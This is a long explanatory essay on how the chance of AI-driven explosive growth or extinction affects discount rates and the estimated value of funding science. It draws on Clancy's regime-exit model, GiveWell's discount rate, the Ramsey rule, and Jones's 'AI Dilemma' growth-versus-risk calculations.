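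Growth seems the worse choice here because Clancy needs to know whether past trends still predict what a policy will do, and AI could break the trends that matter for science without causing a boom. If AI systems did most research, the historical link between public spending on science and later discoveries would be a poor guide, even if the economy were growing at 4 per cent. But someone who expects AI of this kind to spread slowly might reasonably think that many trends in health and income would continue for decades despite it.

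Clancy calls a 2 per cent discount rate a conservative choice. The dangers he models arrive sooner than most of the benefits, so a higher rate makes science look less beneficial.

### GiveWell's allowance for an uncertain future

GiveWell, which recommends charities by their cost-effectiveness, makes a similar allowance. It discounts future income gains at 4 per cent a year, of which 1.4 percentage points are for "temporal uncertainty". *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which Kudymowa and Hu of Rethink Priorities wrote for GiveWell in mid-2023, explains that this covers anything that could stop a programme's expected benefits from materialising, such as political instability, catastrophe or a major change in the structure of the economy.

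Clancy compares his 2 per cent with this figure but sees two differences. GiveWell's figure allows for benefits that fail to appear, while his also allows for worlds in which nobody can tell what the benefits are. GiveWell is also probably thinking of upheavals in the places where its charities work, which are more common than global ones.

The 1.4 per cent is a rough estimate. GiveWell chose a number for each component and added them to reach the 4 per cent total, though one of the two staff members responsible preferred 6 per cent. Joshi, who reviewed the rate for the charity analysts SoGive, considers this method clear and simple but non-standard. Kudymowa and Hu advised keeping the 1.4 per cent, with low confidence, mainly because it was in line with the other estimates they found. SoGive's own figure was 2.3 per cent, and it listed AI as one of five sources of risk. Open Philanthropy's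 global health team generally used 0.225 per cent for effects more than 25 years away, a rate derived from Ord's one in six. Clancy, at the same organisation, chose a rate about nine times as high.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that GiveWell's allowance of 1.4 per cent is too low for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. An even chance of its arrival within 18 years implies an annual chance of 3.8 per cent, and an even chance within 37 years implies 1.9 per cent. The post's author would add 3 percentage points for the shorter timeline, raising the allowance to 4.4 per cent and GiveWell's whole discount rate to 7 per cent.

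The table shows how much of a benefit's value remains at each of these rates. The last column uses 74 years, Clancy's estimate of the average delay between a piece of research and its effect on people's health and income around the world.

| Yearly allowance | Weight after 25 years | Weight after 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, from growth and extinction) | 99% | 96% |
| 0.225% (Open Philanthropy, global health) | 95% | 85% |
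| 0.46% (experts, from growth and extinction) | 89% | 71% |
| 1.4% (GiveWell) | 70% | 35% |
| 2% (Clancy) | 60% | 22% |
| 4.4% (with an even chance of transformative AI in 18 years) | 32% | 4% |

The choice of discount rate matters little for a charity that hands out mosquito nets, because most of the benefits come within a few years. For research, the choice can change the cost-benefit estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

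GiveWell does not appear to have revised the 1.4 per cent to account for AI. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommends a total of 4.3 per cent and notes enormous uncertainty about the inputs. Kudymowa and Hu had recommended the same total. Their extra 0.3 points came from a higher forecast of ordinary income growth and a small correction to a formula. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026), which covers all three evaluations, reports disagreement about how to treat health benefits and how fast extra income loses value, though the evaluators generally accepted the broad approach.

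Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is spending sooner and halving the benefit it requires from each dollar of its global health grants. The main reason is a change in how much money it expects to have, and it gives the prospect of transformative AI as a secondary reason.

### How much the assumptions matter

Clancy's conversion rests on several simplifications, and he acknowledges most of them. Some barely affect the result.

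Adding the chances of extinction and fast growth assumes that no world has both, but AI might first cause a boom and later kill everyone. If the two events were independent, the experts' chance of an exit by 2100 would be 28.8 per cent instead of 30.1 per cent. If every extinction followed a boom, it would be 25 per cent. The yearly chance stays between 0.37 and 0.46 per cent in all three cases.

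Combining answers from different groups matters more. The "expert" column combines AI specialists' views on growth with other experts' views on extinction, and Clancy then uses the result to adjust the forecasts of 14 biosecurity experts. He defends this by noting that experts who worry about one kind of catastrophe tend to worry about others. But fast growth isn't a catastrophe, and the biosecurity experts may have thought it much less likely than the AI experts did. With the 19 per cent median for experts from all fields, the adjusted pandemic forecast is 13.5 per cent. With the 5 per cent from the later survey, it is 11.4 per cent, which is close to the unadjusted forecast.

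Clancy also points out that growth could reach 15 per cent for a few years and then level off. People would be richer than expected, but trends in disease or education might continue much as before. If this happened in half the cases where growth reached 15 per cent, the yearly chance of a real break from past trends, based on the experts' forecasts, would fall to about 0.25 per cent.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a more serious simplification. The experts' estimate of 30 per cent by 2100 could be spread over the years in very different ways. At a constant rate, a benefit in 2060 keeps 84 per cent of its value. It would keep only 70 per cent if all the risk came before 2050, and its full value if the risk all came after 2070. Clancy says he has no confidence in a constant yearly chance and doubts that the superforecasters believed in one.

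Even if the yearly chance that AI transforms the world is constant, nobody knows what it is, and this uncertainty increases the weight that distant benefits should get. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 4 per cent or zero. Discounting at the average, 2 per cent, leaves 13 per cent of a benefit's value after a century. But the benefit keeps its full value if the chance is zero and about 2 per cent of it if the chance is 4 per cent, so the correct weight is the average of the two, about 51 per cent. An analyst who is unsure whether AI will ever transform the world should therefore use a discount rate that declines over time. A fixed 2 per cent may be about right for the next twenty years, but it gives far too little weight to benefits in the far future.

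The assumption with the largest consequences is that the policy cannot affect the exit. For exits caused by AI, Clancy has a reasonable defence, which is that companies drive AI progress and the academic science he studies plays little part in it. The defence fails if faster science brings forward pathogens that could cause extinction, because then it also lowers the chance of ever reaching the period after the exit. The value of that period no longer cancels, and Clancy subtracts

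d × (1 − p) / (1 − p × (1 − d)) × V*

where d is the yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic once the dangerous technology exists, and V* is the value of everything after a regime exit. With p at 0.98 and d as small as the forecasts imply, the fraction in the middle is close to 1, so the loss is roughly d × V*. Someone who thinks the long-run future could be enormously valuable may find that this one term outweighs all the others. The discount rate does nothing to shrink it, because V* is the value of the very period that the basic model leaves out.

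### Growth in the Ramsey rule

Economists usually get from growth to a discount rate by a different route, which the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

The rate r discounts future income or consumption in dollars, and g is the growth of consumption per person. η is relative risk aversion, written as gamma in other formulas. It measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. With η at 1, which is log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η at 2 it is worth a quarter as much. δ discounts wellbeing itself. It can include impatience, and often includes the risk that future people won't exist.

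Many philosophers think impatience is no reason to count future people less, so they would set δ, the part of the rate that reflects impatience, to zero. Kudymowa and Hu cite a survey of over 200 experts on discounting in which the most common answer for δ was also zero, though the average was 1.1 per cent. The table uses a δ of zero to isolate the effect of growth.

| Growth per person | η | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in 20 years |
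|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | $673 |
| 2% | 2 | 4% | $456 |
| 15% | 1 | 15% | $61 |
| 15% | 2 | 30% | $5 |

The rule is an approximation, and in the last row the exact rate is about 32 per cent.

The η × g term discounts benefits because the people who receive them will already be rich, while Clancy's model discounts them because they may not arrive. The size of the boom therefore belongs in η × g, and the regime exit belongs in δ, as a risk that the benefit disappears. An analyst shouldn't count the same boom in both places, because that would discount benefits that have already been removed from the sum.

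The wealth effect can also vanish. Many policies raise income by a percentage rather than a fixed number of dollars. One per cent of a large income is more money than one per cent of a small one, which offsets at least part of the fall in the value of each dollar. Kudymowa and Hu show that the right discount rate for percentage gains is δ + (η − 1) × g. With log utility, this equals δ whatever the growth rate. Clancy uses log utility and treats the gains from science as percentages, so growth of 15 per cent would not by itself make those gains less valuable. In his model, the growth forecast can reduce the value of science only through the regime exit and the pandemic adjustment. With an η of 2, lasting growth of 15 per cent would also have added 15 percentage points to the annual discount rate.

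GiveWell values income gains as if η were 1 but uses 1.59 to calculate its discount rate. Kudymowa and Hu recommend using the same value for both. If that value were 1, the total discount rate would fall from 4 to 2.3 per cent.

When growth is uncertain, the analyst should discount the money separately in each possible future and then average the results, rather than discount at the average growth rate. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of lasting growth at 15 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of growth at 2 per cent, with η at 1 and δ at zero. The present value of $1,000 in 20 years is then 0.25 × $61 + 0.75 × $673, or $520. Discounting at the average growth rate of 5.25 per cent would give $359. The fast-growth future contributes only about $15 of the $520, because money is worth so little in it.

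Climate economists have used this approach to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) replaced a few fixed scenarios with probability distributions for growth, population and emissions. For growth, they combined a statistical model with a survey in which economists gave probabilities for income levels far into the future. They then chose discounting parameters consistent with the growth projections, so that the discount rate is higher in richer futures.

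The Environmental Protection Agency used these projections for its 2023 estimate of $190 a ton. According to the Cato Institute, the official figure had been $42 under President Obama and $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term, and discount rates account for much of the difference.

This is a precedent for putting experts' growth forecasts into an official cost-benefit estimate, but not for including explosive growth. Rennert and colleagues explain in the appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the statistical model produced some implausibly high and low incomes one to three centuries ahead, especially in the top and bottom 1 per cent of outcomes. They limited these extremes before using the projections. A long boom at 15 per cent a year would be one of these extremes, since it would make people more than a thousand times richer within fifty years.

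## What the growth scenarios imply for the value of scientific progress

Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 60 or 70 people who earn $50,000 a year. It assumes a 2 per cent yearly chance of a regime exit. With the 0.46 per cent he derived from the tournament experts' answers, the extra income from science would be worth about 14 times as much. His model counts no benefit from today's science after an exit, so a higher chance of explosive growth makes ordinary science less valuable. Other assumptions about the same boom lead to very different values.

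### Stopping research for a year

Clancy adapted a method from a 2020 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who studies weak links) and Lawrence Summers. They asked what a country would save and lose by stopping all research and development for one year. It would save that year's research spending. But long-run growth in income comes from new technology, so the country would also miss a year of growth and stay poorer by that amount ever after, even if growth then returned to normal. The ratio of benefits to costs is

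(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth of output per worker, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of output that the country spends on innovation. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) works through an example with growth of 1.8 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and innovation spending of 2.7 per cent of output. The ratio is then 13.3, so each dollar of research brings about $13 of benefits.

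The formula assumes that growth stays at g forever, so the missed year of growth costs g × y / (r − g) in present value. Research spending grows with the economy, so the missed growth also lowers research spending in every later year, and the total saving is r × x / (r − g). Dividing the cost by the saving cancels r − g and gives the formula.

Both sums are finite only if r is greater than g. With growth of 15 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives a ratio of 111, which is meaningless because the sums are infinite. Under log utility the discount rate should rise one for one with growth, to 18.2 per cent, and the ratio is then about 31. That is more than twice the original figure, so in this formula faster growth makes research more valuable, the opposite of Clancy's result. However, the formula counts all growth as a result of research, and a boom that would have happened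 anyway is no reason to value this year's research more.

### A world without one year of science

Clancy applies the thought experiment to science alone, meaning research into how the world works. Global spending on this research is about $357 billion a year. He compares a world where science continues with one where it pauses for a year. The pause affects people's incomes, their health and when a new biological danger begins.

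US income per person grows by about 2 per cent a year, and Clancy attributes half of that to new technology. He estimates that inventions whose patents cite scientific papers account for about 30 per cent of the value of technological progress, and guesses that a pause in science would halve progress on them for a year. Another 50 per cent of the value comes from inventions that rely on science indirectly, where he expects progress to slow by a fifth. Together, these slowdowns cut technological progress by a quarter (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so growth from technology falls from 1 to 0.75 per cent for one year. A year of science therefore leaves incomes permanently 0.25 per cent higher. The halving and the fifth are judgement calls, but Clancy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would be very surprised if the true effects were more than twice or less than half his estimates.

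Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 years to spread around the world, so the average person benefits after 74 years. He applies the same delay to health and credits science with about 56 per cent of the rise in life expectancy. A one-year pause in science would therefore set health back by about seven months.

The danger is that advances in biology will let small groups or even individuals engineer deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period when they can do so the "time of perils" and assumes it starts around 2038. Pausing science for a year would delay it by a year. Once it starts, everyone faces an additional yearly probability d of dying in an engineered pandemic. A virus can cross the world in weeks, so the harm begins about 60 years before the average person benefits.

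To compare these effects, Clancy needs a common measure of wellbeing. For each year that a person is alive, he uses

u(t) = 2 + ln(y_t / y_0)

where y_0 is income today and y_t is income in year t. A year in which the person is dead counts as zero. At today's income a year of life is worth 2, and a 1 per cent rise in income adds about 0.01. Saving one year of life is therefore worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year. This exchange rate is a moral assumption that Clancy took from Open Philanthropy. The 0.25 per cent income gain adds 0.0025 to each person's wellbeing every year.

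Clancy, who was 40, checked the formula against his own life. It implies that 40 years of technological progress at 1 per cent a year should make a life 20 to 30 per cent better. He found that plausible after listing remote work, audiobooks, online shopping, vaccines and many smaller conveniences. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was less sure that people's brains allow wellbeing to rise that much. Her doubt matters more in a boom, because 25 years of growth at 15 per cent would make incomes 33 times as high and, by the formula, raise each person's wellbeing to 5.5, almost three times today's level.

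### The return and the break-even risk

Clancy weighs the benefits of science against its dangers with a simple example. A parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild can delay the time of perils by a year. Without the delay, both face an extra year of danger, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes, where d is the annual risk. Science takes so long to produce benefits that only the grandchild gains, with wellbeing about 0.125 per cent higher from income and 0.261 per cent higher from longer life. These gains total 0.386 per cent, so the break-even value of d is about 0.19 per cent a year.

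The full calculation gives similar break-even risks. Clancy adds up the difference in wellbeing between the two worlds, divides it by the $357 billion cost of a year of science, and multiplies by 50,000, because a dollar raises the log income of someone earning $50,000 by about 1/50,000. The result is the return on a dollar of science, measured in dollars given to such a person.

| Source of the added risk | Added yearly risk of death | Return, simple model | Return, detailed health model |
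|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even in the simple model | 0.1545% | 0 | below 0 |
| Break-even in the detailed model | 0.1315% | above 0 | 0 |

The models differ mainly in how they treat population. In the simple model, population grows by 0.6 per cent a year forever, and a pause in science permanently lowers that rate. In the detailed model, 130 million people are born every year whatever happens to science, health gains shrink as more people approach a maximum age of 120, and the population settles at about 13 billion. Clancy prefers the detailed model because it is closer to official population forecasts and depends less on the far future. The detailed model leaves out anyone who would be born only because of better health, so people who value a larger population will think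 its estimate of the returns to science is too low.

Clancy rounds the return to 70 in his summary and to 60 in his closing discussion. These figures come from the May 2024 revision, which added a delay of decades for technology to spread between countries. Summaries of the earlier version give a return of 220 and a break-even risk of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year.

The break-even risk is very high. In 2021, COVID-19 raised the average person's chance of dying by about 0.1 percentage points, so a yearly risk of 0.13 or 0.15 per cent would be worse than repeating that increase every year. The superforecasters' answers imply one extra year like 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' answers imply one about every two and a half years. Even the experts' risk estimate would have to more than triple before a pause became worthwhile.

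The starting date of the danger has little effect on the return. If the danger began next year instead of in 15 years, the experts' return in the simple model would fall from 239 to 227. If the dangerous knowledge is already public and only needs better AI to make it usable, a pause would not delay the danger. The return would then be 305, and science would be worth funding at almost any level of risk.

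A return of $70 per dollar is below the roughly $1,000 that Open Philanthropy looked for in its grants, so the estimate mainly supports attempts to make existing research more productive, rather than simply giving scientists more money. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an invented example in which spending $1 billion a year makes the world's science 10 per cent more effective. That would be like adding $36 billion of research, worth about $2.5 trillion at that rate of return.

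### When the danger includes extinction

The returns above count deaths from pandemics but leave out the future that would be lost if a pandemic killed everyone. Clancy estimates that the yearly extinction risk during the time of perils is 0.00016 per cent based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.0229 per cent, about 140 times as high, based on the experts' answers. Extinction would eliminate the whole value of the period after a regime exit, which he measures in years of the world's present wellbeing.

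With the experts' figures, the net benefit of a year of science equals about eight days of the world's present wellbeing, which is small compared with even a remote chance of losing the future. In the detailed model, a pause is then better if the future after an exit is worth more than 95 years of present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is about 19,000 years. In the simple model, the thresholds are about 470 years with the experts' figures and 91,000 years with the superforecasters' figures.

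Fast growth makes these thresholds only slightly easier to reach. If people became ten times richer, each year of life would be worth 4.3 instead of 2, so 44 such years would be worth as much as 95 today. Someone who discounts future wellbeing can also compare the thresholds with their discount rate. With a constant population and growth of 1 per cent a year, the world's future would be worth 95 years of present wellbeing at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and 19,000 years at 0.05 per cent.

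Clancy still favours faster science. He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right and the experts a 1 in 4 chance. If the experts are right, he sees a 1 in 2 chance that the dangerous discoveries have not already been made, and a 1 in 2 chance that faster science would not bring protection sooner. Multiplying 1/4 by 1/2 by 1/2 gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

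Clancy does not weight that 6 per cent by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. In a rough calculation, a 6 per cent chance of facing the extinction risk that the experts estimate gives an average risk of about 0.0014 per cent, which outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. That threshold would be higher if faster science reduced the risk, and lower if the risk is worse than the experts' median. People who expect humanity to last for many thousands of years could therefore accept Clancy's probabilities and still reject his conclusion. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals.

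### How the exit rate drives the return

In Clancy's model, with p as the yearly chance of no exit, a gain of the same size every year from next year until the exit is worth

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

years of that gain. This ignores population change. At a 2 per cent exit rate, 49 future years count. At the experts' rate the number is about 216, and at the superforecasters' it is about 2,000.

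The gains from science start only after 74 years, so the total must also be multiplied by p^74, the chance of getting that far without an exit. At a 2 per cent exit rate, this leaves 11 years. For 10 billion people and a yearly gain of 0.0025 each, the return from income is about 38, close to the 39 that Clancy's detailed model attributes to income. The table repeats this calculation for other exit rates.

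| Yearly chance of exit | Years that count | Chance of no exit for 74 years | Years that count after the delay | Return from income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (even chance of transformative AI within 18 years) | 25 | 6% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 2% (Clancy's choice) | 49 | 22% | 11 | 38 |
| 0.46% (tournament experts) | 216 | 71% | 154 | 540 |
| 0.14% (same, with the AI experts' later 5% growth forecast) | 713 | 90% | 643 | 2,300 |
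| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 1,999 | 96% | 1,926 | 6,700 |

Replacing the AI experts' 25 per cent with their later 5 per cent quadruples the implied value of science. People who expect transformative AI soon should put the return from income at about 5, less than a seventh of Clancy's figure.

The largest returns are not believable, because they assume that a discovery made today will still be raising incomes by the same percentage in two thousand years. At the experts' exit rate of 0.46 per cent, Clancy's simple model even makes the value of science infinite. Its population grows by 0.6 per cent a year, so the number of future people rises faster than the chance of reaching them falls. The model gives a finite return of 331 only because Clancy chose a higher exit rate.

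### Estimates that assume no exit

Other estimates of the value of progress leave out explosive growth. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, starts with a simplified example in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on research and development and productivity grows by 1 per cent a year. An extra $20 billion increases research by 1 per cent, so growth is 1.01 per cent for one year and everyone's income is 0.01 per cent higher afterwards. Over 50 years and 8 billion people, this does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10 per cent for a year. Giving the $20 billion in cash to people living on $500 a year would do the same amount of good. On Clancy's scale, the research and the cash transfers both have a return of 100.

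Davidson then makes the example more realistic by crediting research with only 40 per cent of productivity growth and assuming that 70 per cent of the gains in the most advanced countries eventually reach the rest of the world. Higher productivity also lets firms buy more machines, which multiplies the gain by 1.5. The remaining adjustments roughly cancel, and the return comes to 45. In a shorter account, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Davidson says the estimate could easily be two or three times too high or too low, even before allowing for omissions such as catastrophic risks.

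Davidson discounts at only 0.2 per cent a year, a tenth of Clancy's rate, but most of the benefits still come within a century because new ideas become harder to find. Each time productivity doubles, the next idea takes about five times as much effort. Extra research today finds some of the easier ideas that later researchers would have found, so its percentage effect on income fades towards zero. Davidson also assumes that population levels off at about 11 billion, after which productivity growth eventually stagnates.

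Clancy's newer calculation assumes steady growth. He released an online calculator in April 2026, and *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* explains the arithmetic with a single year in which US income per person grows by 2.1 per cent instead of 2, before growth returns to 2 per cent. Income per person is about $90,000, so each of 340 million Americans gains $90 a year, or $30.6 billion in total. Over the 25 years that the average American has left before retirement, this adds up to $765 billion. Clancy also assumes that the faster year adds 0.005 years to life expectancy. At $282,000 per year of life, the low end of the US health department's range, that is worth another $479 billion, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

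The calculator gives the same total with a more careful method. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) explains that the calculator projects incomes for 300 years with and without the policy, and measures the gain as the cash payment today that would make people equally well off without the policy. Incomes growing at 2 per cent a year would be about 380 times as high after 300 years, a level that 15 per cent growth would reach in 43 years.

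| Estimate | Assumed growth | What limits the value of later gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers, 2020 | 1.8% a year forever | 5% discount rate | $13 per dollar of research |
| Davidson, 2022 | Slows as population levels off | Fading gains and a 0.2% discount rate | Return of 45 |
| Clancy, 2024 | 1% a year from technology until an exit | 2% yearly chance of exit | Return of 60 to 70 |
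| Clancy, 2026, rough version | 2% a year, except one year at 2.1% | Income gains end at retirement | $1.2 trillion |

The results are not directly comparable because Davidson covers all research and development but leaves out health effects, while Clancy's 2024 return is for science and includes them.

The chance of a boom matters much less in the 2026 example than in the 2024 model, because the benefits start immediately. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year of an exit that ended the gains, the income part would fall from $765 billion to about $595 billion. At 3.8 per cent a year, it would fall to about $480 billion.

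### What a boom might do to the gains

Whether it is reasonable to leave out the years after a boom depends on what the boom does to earlier discoveries.

The gains may continue, so that people in a very rich world are still 0.25 per cent richer because of a year of science long ago. Under log utility, that gain is worth as much as it would be without the boom. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of Clancy's 2 per cent. Removing them raises the number of years that count after the delay from 11 to almost 200, which would make the income gains about 18 times as valuable. That is an upper limit, because some of the 1.6 points should cover AI that causes a catastrophe instead of a boom.

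The increase is much smaller if extra income loses value faster than log utility assumes. The value of a given percentage gain is proportional to income raised to the power 1 − gamma. If gamma is 2, a percentage gain after 25 years of growth at 15 per cent is worth a thirty-third as much as the same gain today, and about a twentieth as much as it would be after 25 years at 2 per cent. An estimate that left out the years after a boom would then be nearly right.

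AI might also soon have made the same discoveries anyway. The income gains from each discovery would end when AI would have made it, and Clancy's estimate would be about right. If AI would have needed ten years after the start of the boom to make the discoveries, the gains would last ten years longer than he assumes and be worth about a fifth more. An early boom could come before most of the world had benefited from the discoveries, although people in rich countries might already have used the resulting technology for decades.

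Davidson's assumption about ideas leads to a more gradual version of this. If each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find, it also cuts the percentage advantage from earlier research to about a fifth. Productivity takes 70 years to double at 1 per cent growth and five years at 15 per cent, so a boom driven by new ideas would remove most of the advantage within a decade. But if the boom came from many more AI workers and few new ideas, the advantage would last. The tournament question covers both kinds of boom.

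The effect could be much larger if science brings the boom forward. Suppose annual growth will jump from 2 to 15 per cent and stay there. If the jump comes a year earlier, people are about 13 per cent richer at every later date. Measured in log income, that is 48 times the ordinary 0.25 per cent gain from a year of science. Bringing the boom forward by eight days would therefore add as much to people's yearly wellbeing as that ordinary gain, and the benefit would probably start sooner. It would be temporary if incomes eventually reached the same ceiling whether or not the boom came early.

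But the effect would be negative if the transition were dangerous enough or if an earlier start left less time to make it safe. Davidson thinks research that hastens advanced AI could have much higher returns, but that in such a scenario Open Philanthropy had a stronger case for reducing the risks than for speeding up the technology. Clancy assumes academic science doesn't affect the timing, but he told 80,000 Hours that video game chips and text people put online for other reasons had probably sped up the development of language models. So some of today's science will probably speed up AI too, though nobody knows by how much.

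The tournament forecast does not favour any of these assumptions, because the question did not cover whether earlier discoveries would keep their value, whether AI would repeat them, or whether science would change the date. An analyst has to choose the assumptions on other grounds, and the choice can change the value of science more than the difference between 25 and 2.75 per cent does.

### Averaging fast and slow growth

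Analysts can also go wrong when they turn a chance of fast growth into a single growth rate. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that incomes grow by 15 per cent a year for the next 25 years and a 75 per cent chance that they grow by 2 per cent a year. Incomes would then end up either 33 or 1.6 times as high as today. The equivalent steady growth rate depends on what the analyst averages.

| What the analyst averages | Income after 25 years, as a multiple of today's | Equivalent yearly growth |
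|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | 3.6 | 5.25% |
| Incomes | 9.5 | 9.4% |
| Log incomes | 3.5 | 5.1% |
| Wellbeing, with gamma at 2 | 2.2 | 3.1% |

Average income is the right figure for estimating something proportional to total output, such as tax revenue. The boom contributes 87 per cent of this average, although it has only a 25 per cent chance. For wellbeing under log utility, the right figure is the average of log incomes. Using average income instead would overstate the gain in wellbeing by about 80 per cent. Averaging the growth rates gives close to the right answer for log utility, but the result is much too high if gamma is 2.

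No single growth rate describes the future well in this example, because incomes grow by either 2 or 15 per cent, never by about 5. A policy that works well at 5 per cent growth might be useless at both 2 and 15 per cent, which is another reason to value each future separately before averaging.

The method of averaging matters only if the boom lasts, and the tournament question did not require it to last. If the boom lasted only one of the 25 years and growth was 2 per cent in the others, averaging growth rates, incomes or log incomes would give the same result, 2.1 per cent.

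## Weighing fast growth against the risk of catastrophe

Clancy's estimate leaves out the boom. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind the weak-links estimates, asks how large a risk of human extinction a boom could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he assumes that AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the start. Under log utility, he finds that society should accept a risk of about one in three. If extra income loses value faster than log utility implies, the acceptable risk falls to between 2 and 5 per cent.

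The 10 per cent growth rate is a thought experiment and not a forecast, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science*. Jones chose a very high rate to make a generous assumption about AI's benefits.

### The break-even risk

In the model, a person who consumes c in a year has wellbeing

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − gamma) / (1 − gamma)

or ū + ln c if gamma is 1. Jones measures c in multiples of what the average American consumes today. Being dead counts as zero, so the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, so Jones sets today's wellbeing at 6. That makes ū equal to 6, 7 and 6.5 for a gamma of 1, 2 and 3.

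If consumption grows at a steady rate g and gamma is above 1, the value of the whole future, per person alive today, is

U = ū / r − 1 / ((gamma − 1) × (r + (gamma − 1) × g))

Here r is 2 per cent a year. Half of it is an ordinary discount on the future, after allowing for births, and the other half is the share of people who die each year. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × U with AI is greater than U without it, so the break-even risk is

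1 − (U without AI / U with AI)

With gamma at 2, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. AI makes the future about 5 per cent more valuable, which justifies a risk of 4.9 per cent. The table gives Jones's results, including an extreme case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. Its first row uses a gamma of 1.01, which gives almost log utility.

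| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite income and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When gamma is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already close to it. With gamma at 2, wellbeing is 6 today, 6.9 at ten times today's income and 7 at infinite income. Higher income can then improve an average American's year by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce wellbeing to zero. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent would also eventually produce much of that gain, so the benefit of AI is only that the gain comes sooner.

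With log utility (a gamma of exactly 1), wellbeing rises without limit as income grows, from 6 today to 8.3 at ten times today's income and 10 at 55 times. In the model, any risk short of certain extinction would therefore be worth taking in return for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher gamma.

### How firm the numbers are

Jones also tries a simpler model in which society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year carries the same risk. Society should stop when a year of life becomes worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth, a 1 per cent yearly risk and log utility, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk to 33 per cent. With gamma at 2, the best choice is only 4.5 years, with a total risk of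 4 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never switch the AI on, even under log utility, because g/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption. The decision can therefore depend on whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

This version assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent. Under near-log utility, this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31 to 14 per cent.

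The right value of gamma is also in doubt. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, puts measured values at around 1.5. Jones's equations then give an acceptable one-time risk of about 10 per cent, between his two main results. The result also depends on the value of a year of life, which Clancy's wellbeing formula sets at 2 instead of 6. His formula looks almost the same as Jones's but makes income much more important relative to survival, and with log utility it would justify a 57 per cent chance of extinction.

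The upper limit on wellbeing might also be too low. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's argument that new products raise the limit, since even infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If a boom brought many new kinds of goods, not just more of the existing ones, it would be worth more than the table implies when gamma is 2 or 3.

People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. If gamma is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of 10 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent, because the extra income would benefit them more. In an interview for *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024), Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. They could then take a risk on everyone's behalf that most people would refuse.

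### If AI also makes people live longer

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent would probably also help cure diseases. Jones considers a case in which it cuts yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises to 29 per cent with gamma at 2 and 26.5 per cent with gamma at 3.

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Lower mortality reduces r from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which raises the value of a steady level of wellbeing from 50 years' worth to 66.7. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent (1 − 50/66.7), whatever gamma is. For anyone with a gamma of 2 or more, the argument for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medical progress. Growth forecasts provide little evidence about that progress, because output could grow very fast while clinical trials and the biology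 of ageing still slowed medicine.

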